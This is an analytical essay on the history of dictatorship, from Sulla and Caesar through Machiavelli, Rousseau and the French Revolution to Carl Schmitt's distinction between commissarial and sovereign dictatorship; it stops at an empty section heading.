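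Rome regained some of its old institutions only when later politicians voted to restore them, years after Sulla resigned. His resignation made those votes possible.

### Caesar's dictatorships

Gaius Julius Caesar commanded an army in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC. When the Senate tried to make him give it up, he invaded Italy, and the consuls fled. The ancient evidence points against Devereaux's assumption that Caesar then renewed his dictatorship every six months until 44.

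| Dictatorship | Date (BC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First | December 49 | Eleven days, after which he resigned |
| Second | Autumn 48 to autumn 47 | One year |
| Third | 46 | One year |
| Fourth | 45 to early 44 | One year at a time, under a vote for ten in succession |
| Perpetual | About February 44 to 15 March 44 | For life |

With no consul in Rome, the praetor Marcus Lepidus, son of the rebel consul, arranged Caesar's first appointment as dictator. Cassius Dio, in *Roman History*, calls this contrary to ancestral custom. Caesar filled the offices for the next year, let almost all the exiles return, and resigned after eleven days, according to his own history of the war. Cincinnatus had taken four days longer. But Dio explains that Caesar could give up the title without losing power because he kept the army and had permission from the senators still in Rome to do whatever he liked.

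Caesar's second dictatorship followed his victory over Pompey in 48. Dio says its one-year term was against all precedent. The augurs protested that Caesar's deputy, Mark Antony, could not be master of the horse for more than six months. People laughed at them because they had already accepted a year-long term for the dictator.

A fixed year may sound safer than Sulla's open-ended term. Vervaet thinks it was the more radical change. Sulla's power was attached to a task, which implied that he would resign when the task was done. Caesar's was attached to the calendar, like a consulship, so when one year ended he could simply start another. In 46, after he defeated his remaining enemies in Africa, the Senate made him dictator for ten years in succession, as Dio records. (Dio dates the third dictatorship from the start of that year, while many modern historians begin it with this vote.)

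Early in 44 BC Caesar became *dictator perpetuo*, dictator for life. Dio calls that year's dictatorship Caesar's fifth, but van den Berge counts four. The counts probably differ because the lifelong grant can be treated either as a new dictatorship or as an extension of the fourth.

When Caesar became dictator for life affects how we read his intentions. At the Lupercalia festival on 15 February, Antony offered him a diadem, the headband of a Greek king, and Caesar refused it in front of the crowd. Devereaux suggests that he took the lifelong dictatorship afterwards, as a more Roman alternative to being king. But Dio places the dictatorship before the festival, and Cicero quotes an official calendar entry for that day in which Caesar is already perpetual dictator. If they are right, Caesar already had lifelong power when he refused the diadem, and he gave up only the title of king.

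The senators had encouraged Caesar by voting him a gilded chair and the office of censor for life, and by agreeing to treat all his future acts as valid. Dio, who preferred monarchy, claims that most of those who proposed the extravagant honours wanted to make Caesar hated so that he would fall sooner.

Caesar's lifelong title helped unite his opponents. Some of his own supporters had probably hoped he would eventually resign, as Sulla had, and now they knew he would not. A group of senators led by Marcus Brutus and Gaius Cassius stabbed him to death at a meeting of the Senate on 15 March.

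### The law against dictators

Within weeks of Caesar's assassination, the consul Antony proposed abolishing the dictatorship. Cicero, in a speech from later that year (*Philippics* 1.3), recalls that the senators accepted the proposal eagerly and without debate because the office had taken on the authority of a king. Dio reports that the resulting law set the death penalty for anyone who proposed or supported a new dictator.

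Dio thought the law addressed the wrong problem, because the crimes came from the armies these men commanded and from their characters, and the title was merely blamed for them. Events over the next two years supported his view. Dio writes that in 43 BC the Senate also abolished the irregular privileges that had helped individuals reach supreme power. But that November, Antony, the younger Lepidus and Caesar's heir Octavian brought their armies to Rome and had the assembly appoint them for five years as a board of three "for reconstituting the republic".

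That was half of the stated purpose (causa) of Sulla's dictatorship. The triumvirs also revived his proscriptions, and Cicero was among those killed. Antony had outlawed the word "dictator" and then taken much the same power under another title, so Devereaux's claim that nobody after Caesar used the dictatorship as a model is true only of the name.

### Why the republic could not stop them

Sulla and Caesar each became dictator only after his army had taken control of Rome. Sulla captured the city as a consul in 88 and as a proconsul in 82, and Caesar invaded Italy as a proconsul. The title gave them a respectable form for power they already held, and the board of three ruled without it. This is evidence against blaming the office itself, on the theory that if a state keeps giving one man nearly unlimited power, somebody will eventually keep it.

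The armies explain much more. A dictator of the old kind commanded farmers for a few months, but Gaius Marius held command continuously from 107 to 100 BC. Sulla's men had served under him for about five years when he landed in Italy, and Caesar's had been with him even longer. Devereaux adds that these soldiers had reason to fear defeat, because a losing general's men might look like criminals. They also wanted land, and their general was more likely than the Senate to get it for them.

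In 67 BC the senior senator Quintus Lutatius Catulus opposed a huge new command for Pompey. In Dio's version of his speech, which Vervaet thinks preserves the substance, Catulus warned that nobody who has held authority for a long time willingly goes back to living by custom. Sulla's reforms had done nothing to shorten long commands. He required consuls to stay in Italy during their year of office, which left the Senate even more dependent on special appointments abroad.

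Still, a general with a loyal army could choose not to seize power. Pompey got the command and became the most powerful general in the Roman world, but when he returned to Italy in 62 BC, he disbanded his soldiers and went home. Long commands made it possible to seize the state, but they don't explain why only some generals did.

Sulla's example fills part of that gap. He had marched on Rome twice, killed his opponents, rewarded his friends and died at home in comfort. Caesar's opponents noticed this too. In a letter of 49 BC, Cicero complained that Pompey, who was by then defending the Senate against Caesar, kept asking why he could not do what Sulla had done. The legal precedent mattered less. Caesar borrowed Sulla's method of becoming dictator by a special law, but he could have found another. Sulla's memory even made the title a liability, and Catulus told his audience in 67 BC that they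 could no longer bear the word "dictator".

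## From Machiavelli to the French Revolution

The word "dictator" slowly regained the good reputation it had lost under Caesar. *Roman dictatorship in the French Revolution* (de Wilde, 2020) shows that until the Revolution, European writers mostly used the word for the old Roman office, and those who judged the office usually praised it. They had read Livy and wanted to know whether a modern republic needed something similar. Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine official who lost his post when the Medici family returned to power in 1512, gave the most influential answer.

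### Machiavelli's case for a lawful emergency office

In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* (1531), Machiavelli starts from the premise that republics act slowly. If the laws provide no faster procedure, a sudden danger leaves a republic with two bad choices: keep to its rules and perish, or break them to survive.

Machiavelli worried that breaking the law sets a dangerous example even when it works. Suppose a city's law forbids troops inside the walls, and a consul brings them in anyway to stop a massacre. Everyone thanks him. Ten years later, another consul brings in troops, claims to have discovered a plot, and arrests his opponents. Anyone who objects now has to explain why the law should be enforced this time. If the law had included a procedure for admitting troops, the second consul would have had to follow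 it or openly break the law.

Machiavelli therefore wanted republics to write the exception into their laws in advance. He pointed to Venice, where a few citizens could decide urgent matters without consulting anyone else, provided they all agreed.

Machiavelli also answered an unnamed writer who blamed the dictatorship for giving Caesar a respectable title. He replied, much as Cassius Dio had, that a title does not give a man an army, and that he can easily find a title once he has one. Machiavelli instead blamed the length of such men's military commands.

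Machiavelli thought the original dictatorship was safe because the term was short, the dictator could deal only with the danger that had led to his appointment, and the Roman people were not yet corrupt. The dictator also could not take authority from the Senate or the people, or replace the city's institutions with new ones. Within these limits he could decide alone and punish without appeal.

The next chapter, *Why the creation of the Decemvirate in Rome*, discusses the ten men whom, according to tradition, the Romans elected in the middle of the fifth century BC to write laws for the city. The Ten held power as lawfully as any dictator, yet they became tyrants in their second year. Machiavelli explains the difference by the terms of their office. The consuls and tribunes had left office when the Ten took over, and the Ten could make laws, whereas a dictator had to work alongside the Senate,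 consuls and tribunes and could abolish none of them. Machiavelli adds that unrestricted authority is always dangerous if it lasts a year or more.

The case of the Ten undermines one of Machiavelli's reasons for trusting dictators. He had counted on the people being uncorrupted, but he now says that this offers no security against absolute power, because whoever holds it will soon corrupt them and gain partisans. His argument then rests mainly on the offices that continued under a dictator, which are also a large part of the best explanation for why no early dictator seized Rome.

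Machiavelli oversimplified Roman history, since dictators such as Hortensius did change the constitution with the voters' consent. Machiavelli may have known this. Van den Berge cites de Wilde's reading that he allowed a dictator to introduce laws that would return the state to its first principles. But later admirers treated the short term and the duty to preserve the constitution as firm legal limits. Those limits may still be sensible for a modern constitution, even if the Romans did not always observe them.

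Machiavelli's claim that republics without such an office will always come to ruin is harder to accept, because Rome went 120 years without a dictator. He could answer that the Senate's final decree did the same job. But the decree was closer to what he warned against than to the remedy he proposed, because no law settled what the consuls could do under it. After a court acquitted Opimius, later consuls had a precedent for killing citizens without trial.

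### Was the dictator sovereign for a few months?

In 1576 the French jurist Jean Bodin defined sovereignty as the absolute and perpetual power of a commonwealth. By that definition a Roman dictator could not be sovereign, however great his powers, because he held only a commission. The power still belonged to those who had given it to him, just as a lord who grants land keeps his superior title to it. When the commission ended, the dictator became an ordinary subject again.

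Bodin did not always separate the two so sharply. Kalyvas points out that he also used the dictatorship as an argument for monarchy. Bodin reasoned that if even the Romans turned to one man whenever they were in serious danger, they were admitting that undivided power works better.

Half a century later, Hugo Grotius rejected Bodin's kind of definition in *The Division of War Into Public and Private*, a chapter of his treatise on the law of war. He called a power sovereign if no other human will can annul its acts. Grotius thought a dictator had such power while in office, and so was sovereign for that time. He argued that how long someone holds a right doesn't change what the right is. Someone who has a right of way across a field only temporarily can cross it just as someone who owns the right can. Permanence adds only dignity and splendour to a power, he thought, and "powers attended with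 equal effects are entitled to equal names".

(Grotius's temporary sovereign is not Schmitt's sovereign dictator. Grotius meant that nobody could overrule the holder, who might still use the power to defend the old constitution and then go home.)

We can test the two arguments with a hypothetical port under siege. The town council gives a colonel full power for sixty days, with no appeal. On day 10 he hangs a baker for hoarding flour. On day 20 he seizes a merchant's ship, and on day 61 he hands in his keys and leaves.

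Bodin would say that the colonel was the council's agent throughout. The council takes back its power on day 61, returns the ship and governs as before. Grotius would reply that a hereditary king could not have treated the baker any worse, and that nobody could have stopped the colonel on day 10.

The example doesn't say whether the council could have dismissed the colonel on day 9, and that decides whether he was sovereign. If it could, he was subject to the council's will all along and was not sovereign even by Grotius's definition. If the council had bound itself to wait sixty days, Grotius's account fits those days better, because the council's ultimate claim to the power would have been no use to the baker.

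The Roman dictator was probably not sovereign by this test. The assembly gave Minucius powers equal to those of Fabius in the middle of a war, and the tribunes made Manlius Imperiosus resign. Grotius based his view of the office on passages in Livy and Cicero that made it sound more absolute than it was. His principle is still useful for drafting emergency laws. An emergency power is limited before its end date only if someone else can withdraw it or overrule its holder. Reversing the holder's decisions afterwards will help the merchant but not the baker.

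### Spinoza's council and Rousseau's silent laws

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza addressed the problem in a political treatise that he left unfinished when he died in 1677. Like Machiavelli, he thought a republic needed a way to correct the faults that build up in it. But he considered a dictator's power essentially royal, and he argued that a republic could not become a monarchy even briefly without endangering its constitution.

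His remedy, as Kalyvas describes it, was to give the dictator's power permanently to a council of "syndics". Its members would be too numerous to divide the state among themselves or conspire together. They would deal with emergencies, suppress vice and bring the republic back to its original principles.

A council makes it harder for one ambitious man to seize the state. But to get this protection, Spinoza gave up the end date, which made emergency power a regular part of government. A large council also brings back some of the delay that led Machiavelli to recommend a dictator. Returning a republic to its first principles is also a much vaguer task than defeating an army. Sulla, who thought he was doing something similar, decided for himself what the principles were.

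Jean-Jacques Rousseau returned to the idea of a short-term dictator in *The Social Contract* (1762, book 4, chapter 6). He held that the people are sovereign and that only they can make laws, which a government then applies to particular cases. De Wilde explains that Rousseau distinguished two degrees of emergency. In a lesser one, it is enough to concentrate the government's power in one or two of its members, who remain bound by the laws. If the laws prevent the state from saving itself, it should name a supreme chief who suspends them all for a very short period that nobody may extend.

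This chief "can do anything, except make laws". The rule follows from Rousseau's theory of sovereignty. If a dictator suspends the law against arrest without charge, that law still exists and applies again when he leaves office. If he wrote a new law on arrests, he would be speaking for the people, which Rousseau thought nobody could do. The rule is meant to ensure that the dictator leaves the laws as he found them.

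Forbidding the dictator to make laws works less well as a limit on his other acts. He can execute people, confiscate their land or cancel an election without making a law, and the results will remain when the laws apply again. He must also give orders to govern at all. A one-week curfew is easy to classify as an emergency order, but a set of rationing rules that binds the whole country for a year looks much like a law, whatever he calls it.

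Rousseau used Cicero to show why a republic should appoint a dictator when it needs one. The final decree had left Cicero bound by the laws, so Rousseau thought the Romans were right to hold him to account for executing Catiline's supporters. A dictator could have executed them lawfully. This is Machiavelli's argument, applied to a consul who had broken the rules for a good cause.

But Rousseau never explained who appoints the dictator. Rome had a Senate and consuls to do it, while his republic had only the assembled people and the government, and Kalyvas sees a problem with each. In Rousseau's theory, the people's will is reliable only when it makes general rules, so the people cannot properly choose a particular man and put him above the law. If the government chooses him, it can suspend the authority of the people it serves whenever it declares a crisis. Kalyvas suspects that Rousseau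 left the question open because he was undecided.

Elsewhere in the book, Rousseau says that a people can appoint its first government by having the assembly turn itself briefly into a democratic government and name the officials. The people could appoint a dictator in the same way, by passing a general law that creates the office and then acting as a government to fill it. This removes most of the theoretical difficulty, but the citizens would have to assemble during the emergency.

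### How "dictator" became an accusation

Rousseau's dictator acted for the people, but Montesquieu had written, in works of 1734 and 1748, that the patricians appointed dictators to defend themselves from the plebeians. He approved of this, because he believed liberty depended on a balance between the aristocracy and the people. After 1789, an office with that history was hard to recommend to an assembly that claimed to represent the sovereign people.

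The first prominent figure accused of wanting to be dictator was the Marquis de Lafayette, who commanded the National Guard in Paris. In 1790 the politician Mirabeau made the charge in the Assembly and in secret notes to the royal court. Lafayette had made it easier to believe by privately describing his authority as a kind of dictatorship, belonging to a society named after Cincinnatus, and speaking of retiring to his vine and fig tree when the crisis was over.

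In February 1791 another deputy, Goupil, made the same accusation against Mirabeau, who had no troops and had merely tried to impose his will on the Assembly. By then the word meant little more than "despot".

Only Jean-Paul Marat, a radical journalist, openly asked for a dictator. In July 1790 he proposed that the people elect one for three days to punish "bad citizens". He later suggested chaining the dictator's feet to a ball to keep him under the people's control. Like Rousseau, Marat wanted a short term and a worthy dictator, but he wanted the dictator to purge the state, including the Assembly.

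His proposal embarrassed his allies in the Jacobin Club, the most powerful radical society. In September 1792 France abolished the monarchy and gave power to a newly elected National Convention. There the Jacobins' rivals, the Girondins, accused Marat, Danton and Maximilien Robespierre of plotting to rule together. Danton and Georges Couthon demanded death for anyone who proposed a dictatorship, much as Antony's law had in 44 BC. Robespierre replied that he had neither the money nor the armies to become dictator.

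De Wilde argues that the deputies rejected dictatorship because it was associated early on with the aristocratic office Montesquieu described. That is probably part of the reason, but the speeches he quotes suggest that fear of a popular general like Caesar mattered at least as much. Mirabeau complained about Lafayette's control of the Guard, Robespierre warned of a "new Caesar" among the generals, and the Jacobin Collot d'Herbois called Lafayette a new Sulla. De Wilde also emphasises that the deputies of 1792 wanted to keep power in the Convention, which explains why the charge of dictatorship could hurt Robespierre even though he had no army.

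The Jacobins still wanted exceptional powers, and they justified them with Cicero's example instead. In November 1792 Robespierre defended arrests outside the law by recalling that Cicero had crushed Catiline's conspiracy. He said the people had approved afterwards, but he did not mention Cicero's exile. De Wilde notes that this precedent suited Robespierre better than Rousseau's dictator did, because that dictator's job was to protect an existing constitution and Robespierre wanted to defeat the opponents of revolutionary change.

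The Jacobins avoided the title of dictator and so avoided its limits, since a dictator had a task and was supposed to leave office. Cicero's maxim that the people's safety is the highest law sets no time limit and forbids no specific acts. The philosopher Gabriel Bonnot de Mably, who died before the Revolution, had quoted the same maxim, but he wanted a law requiring the legislature to repair the government after every war so that extraordinary measures did not become ordinary. The Jacobins appealed to public safety to defend the prison massacres of September 1792, the king's execution and the revolutionary courts, without any such provision for repair.

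### A government that was revolutionary until peace

In the spring of 1793 France was at war with Austria, Prussia, Britain and Spain, and a revolt had broken out in the Vendée, in the west. On 6 April the Convention created the Committee of Public Safety, which at first had nine members, all deputies. The Committee supervised the ministers and could take urgent measures for defence. Its mandate expired after one month unless the Convention renewed it.

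Bertrand Barère, who became a member of the Committee, had assured the Convention the day before that this was not a dictatorship, because the Committee would answer to the deputies and could not make laws. On paper he was right, since the Committee had a short term, as Machiavelli demanded, and no power to make laws, as Rousseau required, and the Convention that appointed it stayed in session.

In June the Convention completed a democratic constitution, which the voters approved that summer but which never took effect. On 10 October 1793, after a report by Robespierre's ally Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just, the deputies suspended it and decreed that the provisional government would be revolutionary until peace. The decree also put ministers, generals and local authorities under the Committee's supervision and required it to report to the Convention every week.

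"Until peace" resembles a Roman causa because it ties the power to a task instead of a date. The Romans, however, could see whether an enemy army had left. The Committee directed the war and counted royalists, hoarders and rival politicians at home as part of the same danger, so nobody outside the government could easily check whether all the conspirators were gone.

The government also had no working constitution to restore. The constitution of 1791 had fallen with the king, and the one of 1793 had never taken effect. For this reason, Schmitt later made the Convention a leading example of sovereign dictatorship.

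The monthly renewals did little to restrain the Committee. It had twelve members by late September 1793, and eleven kept their places until the following July. The twelfth, Hérault de Séchelles, was guillotined in April 1794, as was Danton, who had helped set up the Committee. Deputies who thought of voting against renewal knew that the Convention had expelled the leading Girondins in June 1793, while armed Parisians surrounded the building, and that many of those expelled were dead by the end of the year.

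Revolutionary courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death during this period, which became known as the Terror. On 10 June 1794 a new law denied defence counsel to people accused before the Revolutionary Tribunal in Paris and left the court only two verdicts, acquittal or death. Executions in the city rose sharply even as the military danger receded. On 26 June the French won an important victory at Fleurus, in what is now Belgium.

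On 26 July Robespierre told the Convention that there were traitors in it and on its committees, but he would not name them all. He also complained that his enemies called him a dictator to blame him alone for the Committee's decisions. Many deputies now had more to fear from waiting than from acting. The next day, 9 Thermidor in the revolutionary calendar, they ordered his arrest, and he died on the guillotine on 28 July. His opponents called him a dictator to justify the execution. De Wilde adds that some of his former supporters did so too, to shift the blame for the Terror onto him.

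The Convention then required a quarter of the Committee's members to leave every month and wait a month before returning. In August it divided much of the Committee's power among other committees. But the deputies replaced the constitution of 1793 without bringing it into force. The new one took effect in the autumn of 1795, when France was still at war with Britain and Austria.

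## Carl Schmitt's two kinds of dictatorship, 1921 to 1928

By the twentieth century, people used the word "dictatorship" both for the office of Cincinnatus and for the rule of the French revolutionaries. Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) wrote *Dictatorship* (1921) to explain how the word came to cover such different things.

From 1915 Schmitt served in Munich on the military staff that administered martial law. According to Michael Hoelzl and Graham Ward, who translated his book, radical socialists proclaimed a soviet republic there in the spring of 1919, and the volunteer troops who retook the city executed hundreds of communists. Schmitt denied in his preface that current arguments about dictatorship and terror had prompted the book, and he had indeed published an essay on dictatorship and the state of siege in 1916. But it is hard to believe that events in Munich had no influence on the book.

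### Every dictatorship assumes something normal

Schmitt gave his shortest definition of dictatorship in a 1926 encyclopedia article, which Endnotes has published in English. He defined it as the use of state power, free of legal limits, to overcome an abnormal situation such as war or civil unrest. Calling a situation abnormal requires some idea of what is normal, so every dictatorship presupposes a normal state of affairs that the dictator is supposed either to restore or to bring about.

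People disagree about what is normal, so they disagree about who is a dictator. Suppose a government with a large elected majority closes newspapers and jails their editors without trial. A liberal, who thinks of individual rights as normal, will call this a dictatorship. Someone who cares only that the majority rules may not. A revolutionary may say that the old order, including its free newspapers, was the real dictatorship. By Schmitt's time, writers had called Napoleon, Bismarck, Disraeli and Pope Pius IX dictators.

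Schmitt narrowed the word "dictator" by requiring a specific task. A dictator must aim at a definite result and make himself unnecessary by achieving it, or he is a despot. An absolute king was not a dictator, although no parliament or court could stop him, because his task was the general welfare of his kingdom, which could never be completed.

Schmitt compared dictatorship to self-defence, where the necessary response depends on the attack. He thought this explained how a constitution can remain valid while a dictator suspends part of it, since the dictator makes an exception for one situation without repealing the rule.

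### From the king's commissars to the people's

The term "commissarial" comes from the commissars of early modern kings. Jean Bodin, who thought a Roman dictator held only a commission, explained how a commissar differed from an ordinary official. A judge held a permanent post whose duties were set by law, and the king couldn't change those duties without changing the law, which gave the judge some independence. A commissar received a particular job by royal order, followed instructions and could lose the job at any moment. He had no power against the king, even though he might have more power over a province than any judge in it.

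Absolute monarchs used commissars to get around established officials and the estates, the assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns. When the king decided that a province needed exceptional measures, a commissar carried them out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the king was not a dictator, because he acted on his own authority and people expected him to govern by law in normal times.

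Oliver Cromwell, who ruled England after its civil war, came closer to the modern case. Schmitt considered him a commissarial dictator for the period when he commanded the Long Parliament's army. In April 1653 Cromwell dissolved the Parliament that had commissioned him, and after that he had no earthly superior. But he claimed that his power came from God. Schmitt therefore considered him a sovereign but not a sovereign dictator, because a sovereign dictator must claim to act for the people.

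Schmitt found the parts of his idea of sovereign dictatorship in Rousseau's *The Social Contract*. It describes a dictator, who can suspend laws but not make them, and a lawgiver, a wise outsider who drafts a people's laws but has no power to enact them. Rousseau kept the two roles apart. Schmitt's sovereign dictatorship combines them, giving the lawgiver the power to sweep away the old laws and impose his own.

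Emmanuel Sieyès, a priest who became a leading politician of the French Revolution, supplied the justification by arguing that the nation always keeps its constituent power, so its representatives may do anything in its name. Schmitt noticed that the representatives depend entirely on the nation's will, yet the nation has no definite will until they give it one. A commissar of the people who is unsure of his instructions therefore has nobody to ask, whereas a king's commissar could ask the king.

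The Convention was in this position when it suspended the constitution of 1793. Schmitt argued that it had completed its mandate once the voters approved the text, and that nothing in the text allowed a suspension. The Convention could therefore only appeal directly to the people, claiming that war and counter-revolution kept them from using their power. He also held that the Convention was legally the dictator, however much Robespierre dominated it, because the Committee of Public Safety had no power of its own.

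### Five questions that separate the two kinds

| Question | Commissarial dictatorship | Sovereign dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the dictator? | An office that the constitution authorises to do so | Nobody under the old constitution; the holder claims a commission from the people |
| Which law is in force? | The existing constitution, even if the dictator suspends parts of it | No constitution; the old one has gone and the new one has not begun |
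| What is the task? | To remove a danger so that the constitution can work again | To make a new constitution possible, and often to write it |
| What may the dictator change? | Conditions on the ground, by temporary measures | Anything, including the basic rules of government |
| Who declares the end? | Ideally, whoever gave the commission | The holder, usually by bringing a new constitution into force |

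Schmitt's two kinds of dictatorship can exist at the same time, with one acting for the other, as in France in 1848. A revolution overthrew the king in February, and voters then elected a National Assembly to write a constitution. When workers in Paris rebelled in June, the Assembly gave General Louis-Eugène Cavaignac the power to crush them, and it then ordered the deportation of the rebels he had arrested. People spoke of Cavaignac's dictatorship, but Schmitt considered him only a commissar, because the Assembly had given him his task. The sovereign dictator, in Schmitt's view, was the Assembly, because no constitution limited it.

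The German National Assembly of 1919 also counts as a sovereign dictatorship, although voters had elected it and it finished its work in only six months. It met in February, after the emperor had abdicated, and no constitution limited it until its own came into force in August.

That constitution founded the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy until 1933, with an elected Reich President as head of state. Article 48 let him take the measures needed to restore public safety, use the army and temporarily suspend seven basic rights. The Reichstag, the national parliament, could make him withdraw a measure. Parliament was supposed to settle the details in a further law but had not passed one by June 1926.

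Schmitt classified the president's power as commissarial because it came from the constitution and was meant to protect it. The president could not lawfully use it to turn the republic into a monarchy. Within that limit, his powers were broad. Eugen Schiffer, a justice minister, had told the National Assembly that the president could even use poison gas against cities if restoring order required it.

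This example does not fit its label neatly. In an appendix to the 1928 edition of *Dictatorship*, based on a 1924 lecture, Schmitt admitted that until the missing law was passed, the president's power was in substance a remnant of the Assembly's sovereign dictatorship. He warned that postponing the law indefinitely could undermine the constitution. It is usually easy to establish the source of a power, but hard to judge from that how much damage the holder can do.

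Schmitt's last example is the dictatorship of the proletariat. Marx and Engels used the phrase for the rule of the working class between capitalism and communism, and the Bolsheviks used it to justify seizing the Russian state. Schmitt thought it presupposed a sovereign dictatorship like the Convention's, and he cited an address of March 1850 in which Engels took the France of 1793 as a model. But this dictatorship is supposed to end when the state withers away. Unlike the start of a new constitution, that end has no definite date, because nobody knows how to tell when a state has finished withering away.

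Soviet Russia's 1918 constitution complicates Schmitt's classification. According to Kalyvas, it made the dictatorship of the proletariat the form of the transitional state, becoming the first constitution since the Roman Republic's to formally include a dictatorship. Schmitt believed that no sovereign dictatorship could exist while a constitution was in force. He would probably have answered that the Soviet document was only a stopgap, since a ruler with unlimited power can replace a constitution whenever he likes. That answer is reasonable, but it means we can't tell which law is in force just by checking whether a country has a written constitution.

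### A party that decides when the people are free

In the 1926 article, Schmitt also mentions a revolutionary party that seizes power in the name of the people's true will. It promises to rule only until the people can express that will freely, but the party decides when that is. Schmitt counts this as a sovereign dictatorship and does not say whether anyone could hold the party to its promise.

Suppose such a party takes over a country of large estates. It says that the peasants can't vote freely while landlords own their houses, and it promises an election once it has divided up the land. It may well be right about the landlords. Four years later the estates are gone, but the party would clearly lose an election. It now says that priests and foreign newspapers have misled the peasants, and it treats its own unpopularity as evidence that the people are not yet free.

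Schmitt traced this reasoning to Rousseau, who thought even a unanimous vote does not reveal the general will if the voters have become slavish. A minority that considers itself virtuous can then claim to be forcing the others to be free. The Bolsheviks were a minority in Russia's elected Constituent Assembly, with only about a quarter of the seats, and they closed it in January 1918 after a single sitting.

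Schmitt gives a partial answer in *Dictatorship*. He argued that people can describe an existing obstacle more clearly than a future condition, so the enemy a dictator has to remove defines his task. This works for the landlords, because anyone can check whether the estates still exist, but it fails when the party can name the next enemy. Schmitt also required that a dictatorship aim to make itself unnecessary, which doesn't help much because a party can profess that aim for decades.

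The assemblies of 1848 and 1919 are easier to judge than the party because each began with an election and ended with a constitution, and the public could see both events. Schmitt calls the assemblies and the party sovereign dictatorships because none of them has a legal superior. But for someone deciding whether to trust a provisional ruler, whether the public can see its rule begin and end matters more than whether it has a legal superior.

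### The sovereign who decides on the exception

In *Political Theology*, first published in German in 1922, Schmitt (1985) turned from the dictator to the person who decides that a dictator is necessary. The book begins with his most famous sentence, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He used "exception" to mean a danger so extreme that the ordinary legal order can't deal with it.

Schmitt starts from the claim that laws work only when life is fairly normal. A law on evictions, for example, assumes that there are courts, addresses and police. In a civil war there may be none of these, so someone has to judge whether conditions are normal enough for the law to apply. Lawmakers can't make this judgement in advance, because they can't foresee every emergency or list the measures it will require. Schmitt concluded that a constitution can at most specify who may act, and that this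 person is the sovereign if nobody can check him.

In a commissarial dictatorship, as in early Rome, one person or body decides that there is an emergency and another deals with it. Schmitt's sovereign decides both whether there is an extreme emergency and what to do about it. LSE's *Book Review Dictatorship by Carl Schmitt* concludes that Schmitt's two kinds of dictatorship soon merged into this idea of sovereignty.

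That goes slightly too far. George Schwab, who translated *Political Theology*, points out that Schmitt still regarded the Reich President as a commissar who could suspend the constitution but not abolish it. However, the new definition leaves out the superior who can recall the dictator, on whom the earlier distinction depended.

The Roman Republic is a problem for the definition. Its Senate, consuls, tribunes and assembly shared control over the dictatorship, and none of them had the final decision that Schmitt considered essential. Yet Rome had a working legal order for centuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about modern democracies in which nobody can suspend the law altogether. It suggests that, since such legal systems plainly exist, Schmitt must have meant that they lack legitimacy once nobody can guarantee normal conditions.

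### Can the law say who decides?

The Stanford Encyclopedia questions Schmitt's argument on the ground that laws settle who may make a decision as well as how people should behave. A legislature can't predict the next epidemic, but it can let the health minister declare an emergency, require parliament to confirm it within a week, and allow a court to release people detained without cause. Any of them may make mistakes, but none needs to be sovereign in Schmitt's sense.

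Schmitt anticipated part of this. He accepted that time limits, mutual checks and lists of permitted powers make the question of sovereignty less important, but he denied that they remove it. If parliament cannot meet, or the listed powers are too weak, somebody will act anyway, and in Schmitt's view that person's authority does not depend on whether the constitution mentions him.

Schmitt was right that no text can guarantee its own observance. But the same is true in peacetime, when a president who loses an election may refuse to leave, and that possibility does not make every president sovereign. He also moved too quickly from the fact that nobody can foresee an emergency to the conclusion that nobody can limit the response. A rule against torturing prisoners, or against extending one's own term of office, does not require predicting the danger. Lawmakers can prohibit such measures completely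 and still leave the list of permitted ones open.

### Did Schmitt slide into Caesarism?

At the beginning of *Dictatorship*, Schmitt complained that modern writers confused dictatorship with Caesarism, the personal rule of a leader who claims popular support, and overlooked the dictator's commission. In *From Constitutional Technique to Caesarist Ploy* (2004), John McCormick accuses Schmitt of the same confusion. He finds it rather cryptic by the end of *Dictatorship*, more direct in *Political Theology*, and unmistakable in Schmitt's later Weimar writings. In *Emergency Powers* (2009), McCormick also argues that readers underestimate how much the sentence about the exception matters to the development of Schmitt's thought.

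In his introduction to *Political Theology*, Schwab defends Schmitt, who he believes wanted to save the republic. In 1932 Schmitt argued that parties that would abolish the constitution should not have an equal chance to win power under it, and the Nazis and Communists were the obvious targets. Schmitt would have had little reason to propose this if he had been preparing the way for Hitler.

Even if that charge against Schmitt is false, McCormick's can still be true. Schmitt wanted the president to protect the constitution, and he trusted the president more than he trusted parliament or a court. The Stanford Encyclopedia says his defence of the constitution in those years is at times hardly distinguishable from a call for a more authoritarian one. McCormick's charge is persuasive because the dictator Schmitt described in 1921 had a superior who could end his commission, whereas his later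 president had very little above him except the people, who could not easily give him instructions.

Herrero, in *Carl Schmitt on the Transformations of the People in Modernity*, defends Schmitt differently. She reads him as diagnosing modern politics, which in her view must be authoritarian populism because it grew out of the French Revolution. If she is right, Schmitt described the slide into Caesarism but did not recommend it. France after 1848 fits her reading, since the president elected under the new constitution overthrew it in 1851, but one case can't show that every modern state must end this way. Schmitt also advised on what powers presidents should have, which her reading does not explain.

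### Is the modern kind really new?

Schmitt thought the meaning of dictatorship changed fundamentally between the eighteenth century and the Russian Revolution. Kalyvas disagrees. He sees preservation as the core of the idea throughout its history, and finds three other features that persist from Rome to Lenin: rulers free power from its usual limits, treat the situation as an exception and expect to manage the crisis rationally. Lenin himself drew the connection in a November 1918 speech, boasting that the Bolsheviks had translated dictatorship "from abstruse Latin into plain Russian".

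All four features fit both Cincinnatus and the Bolsheviks, but none concerns whether there was a constitution to return to, which is the difference Schmitt cared about. Schmitt also agreed that the two kinds have much in common, since in both the dictator has a commission to achieve a particular result. Kalyvas is more convincing about the history. Spinoza had already given his emergency council the job of returning a republic to its founding principles, so the idea of using dictatorship to remake the state was older than the Revolution.

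*Schmitt, Locke, and the Limits of Liberalism* makes a different criticism, that debates about emergency power rely on overly rigid oppositions, including the one between sovereign and commissarial dictatorship. The English philosopher John Locke, for instance, allowed rulers a "prerogative" to act for the public good without a law, and sometimes against one. Schmitt read Locke as a strict legalist and missed this.

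Sulla is also hard to classify. A law authorised his appointment, and Rome still had consuls and assemblies while he was dictator, so he looks at least partly commissarial on the first two questions in the table. He looks sovereign on the other three. It is therefore more useful to answer the five questions separately than to use them to force every ruler into one of two categories.

### Schmitt's service to the Nazi regime

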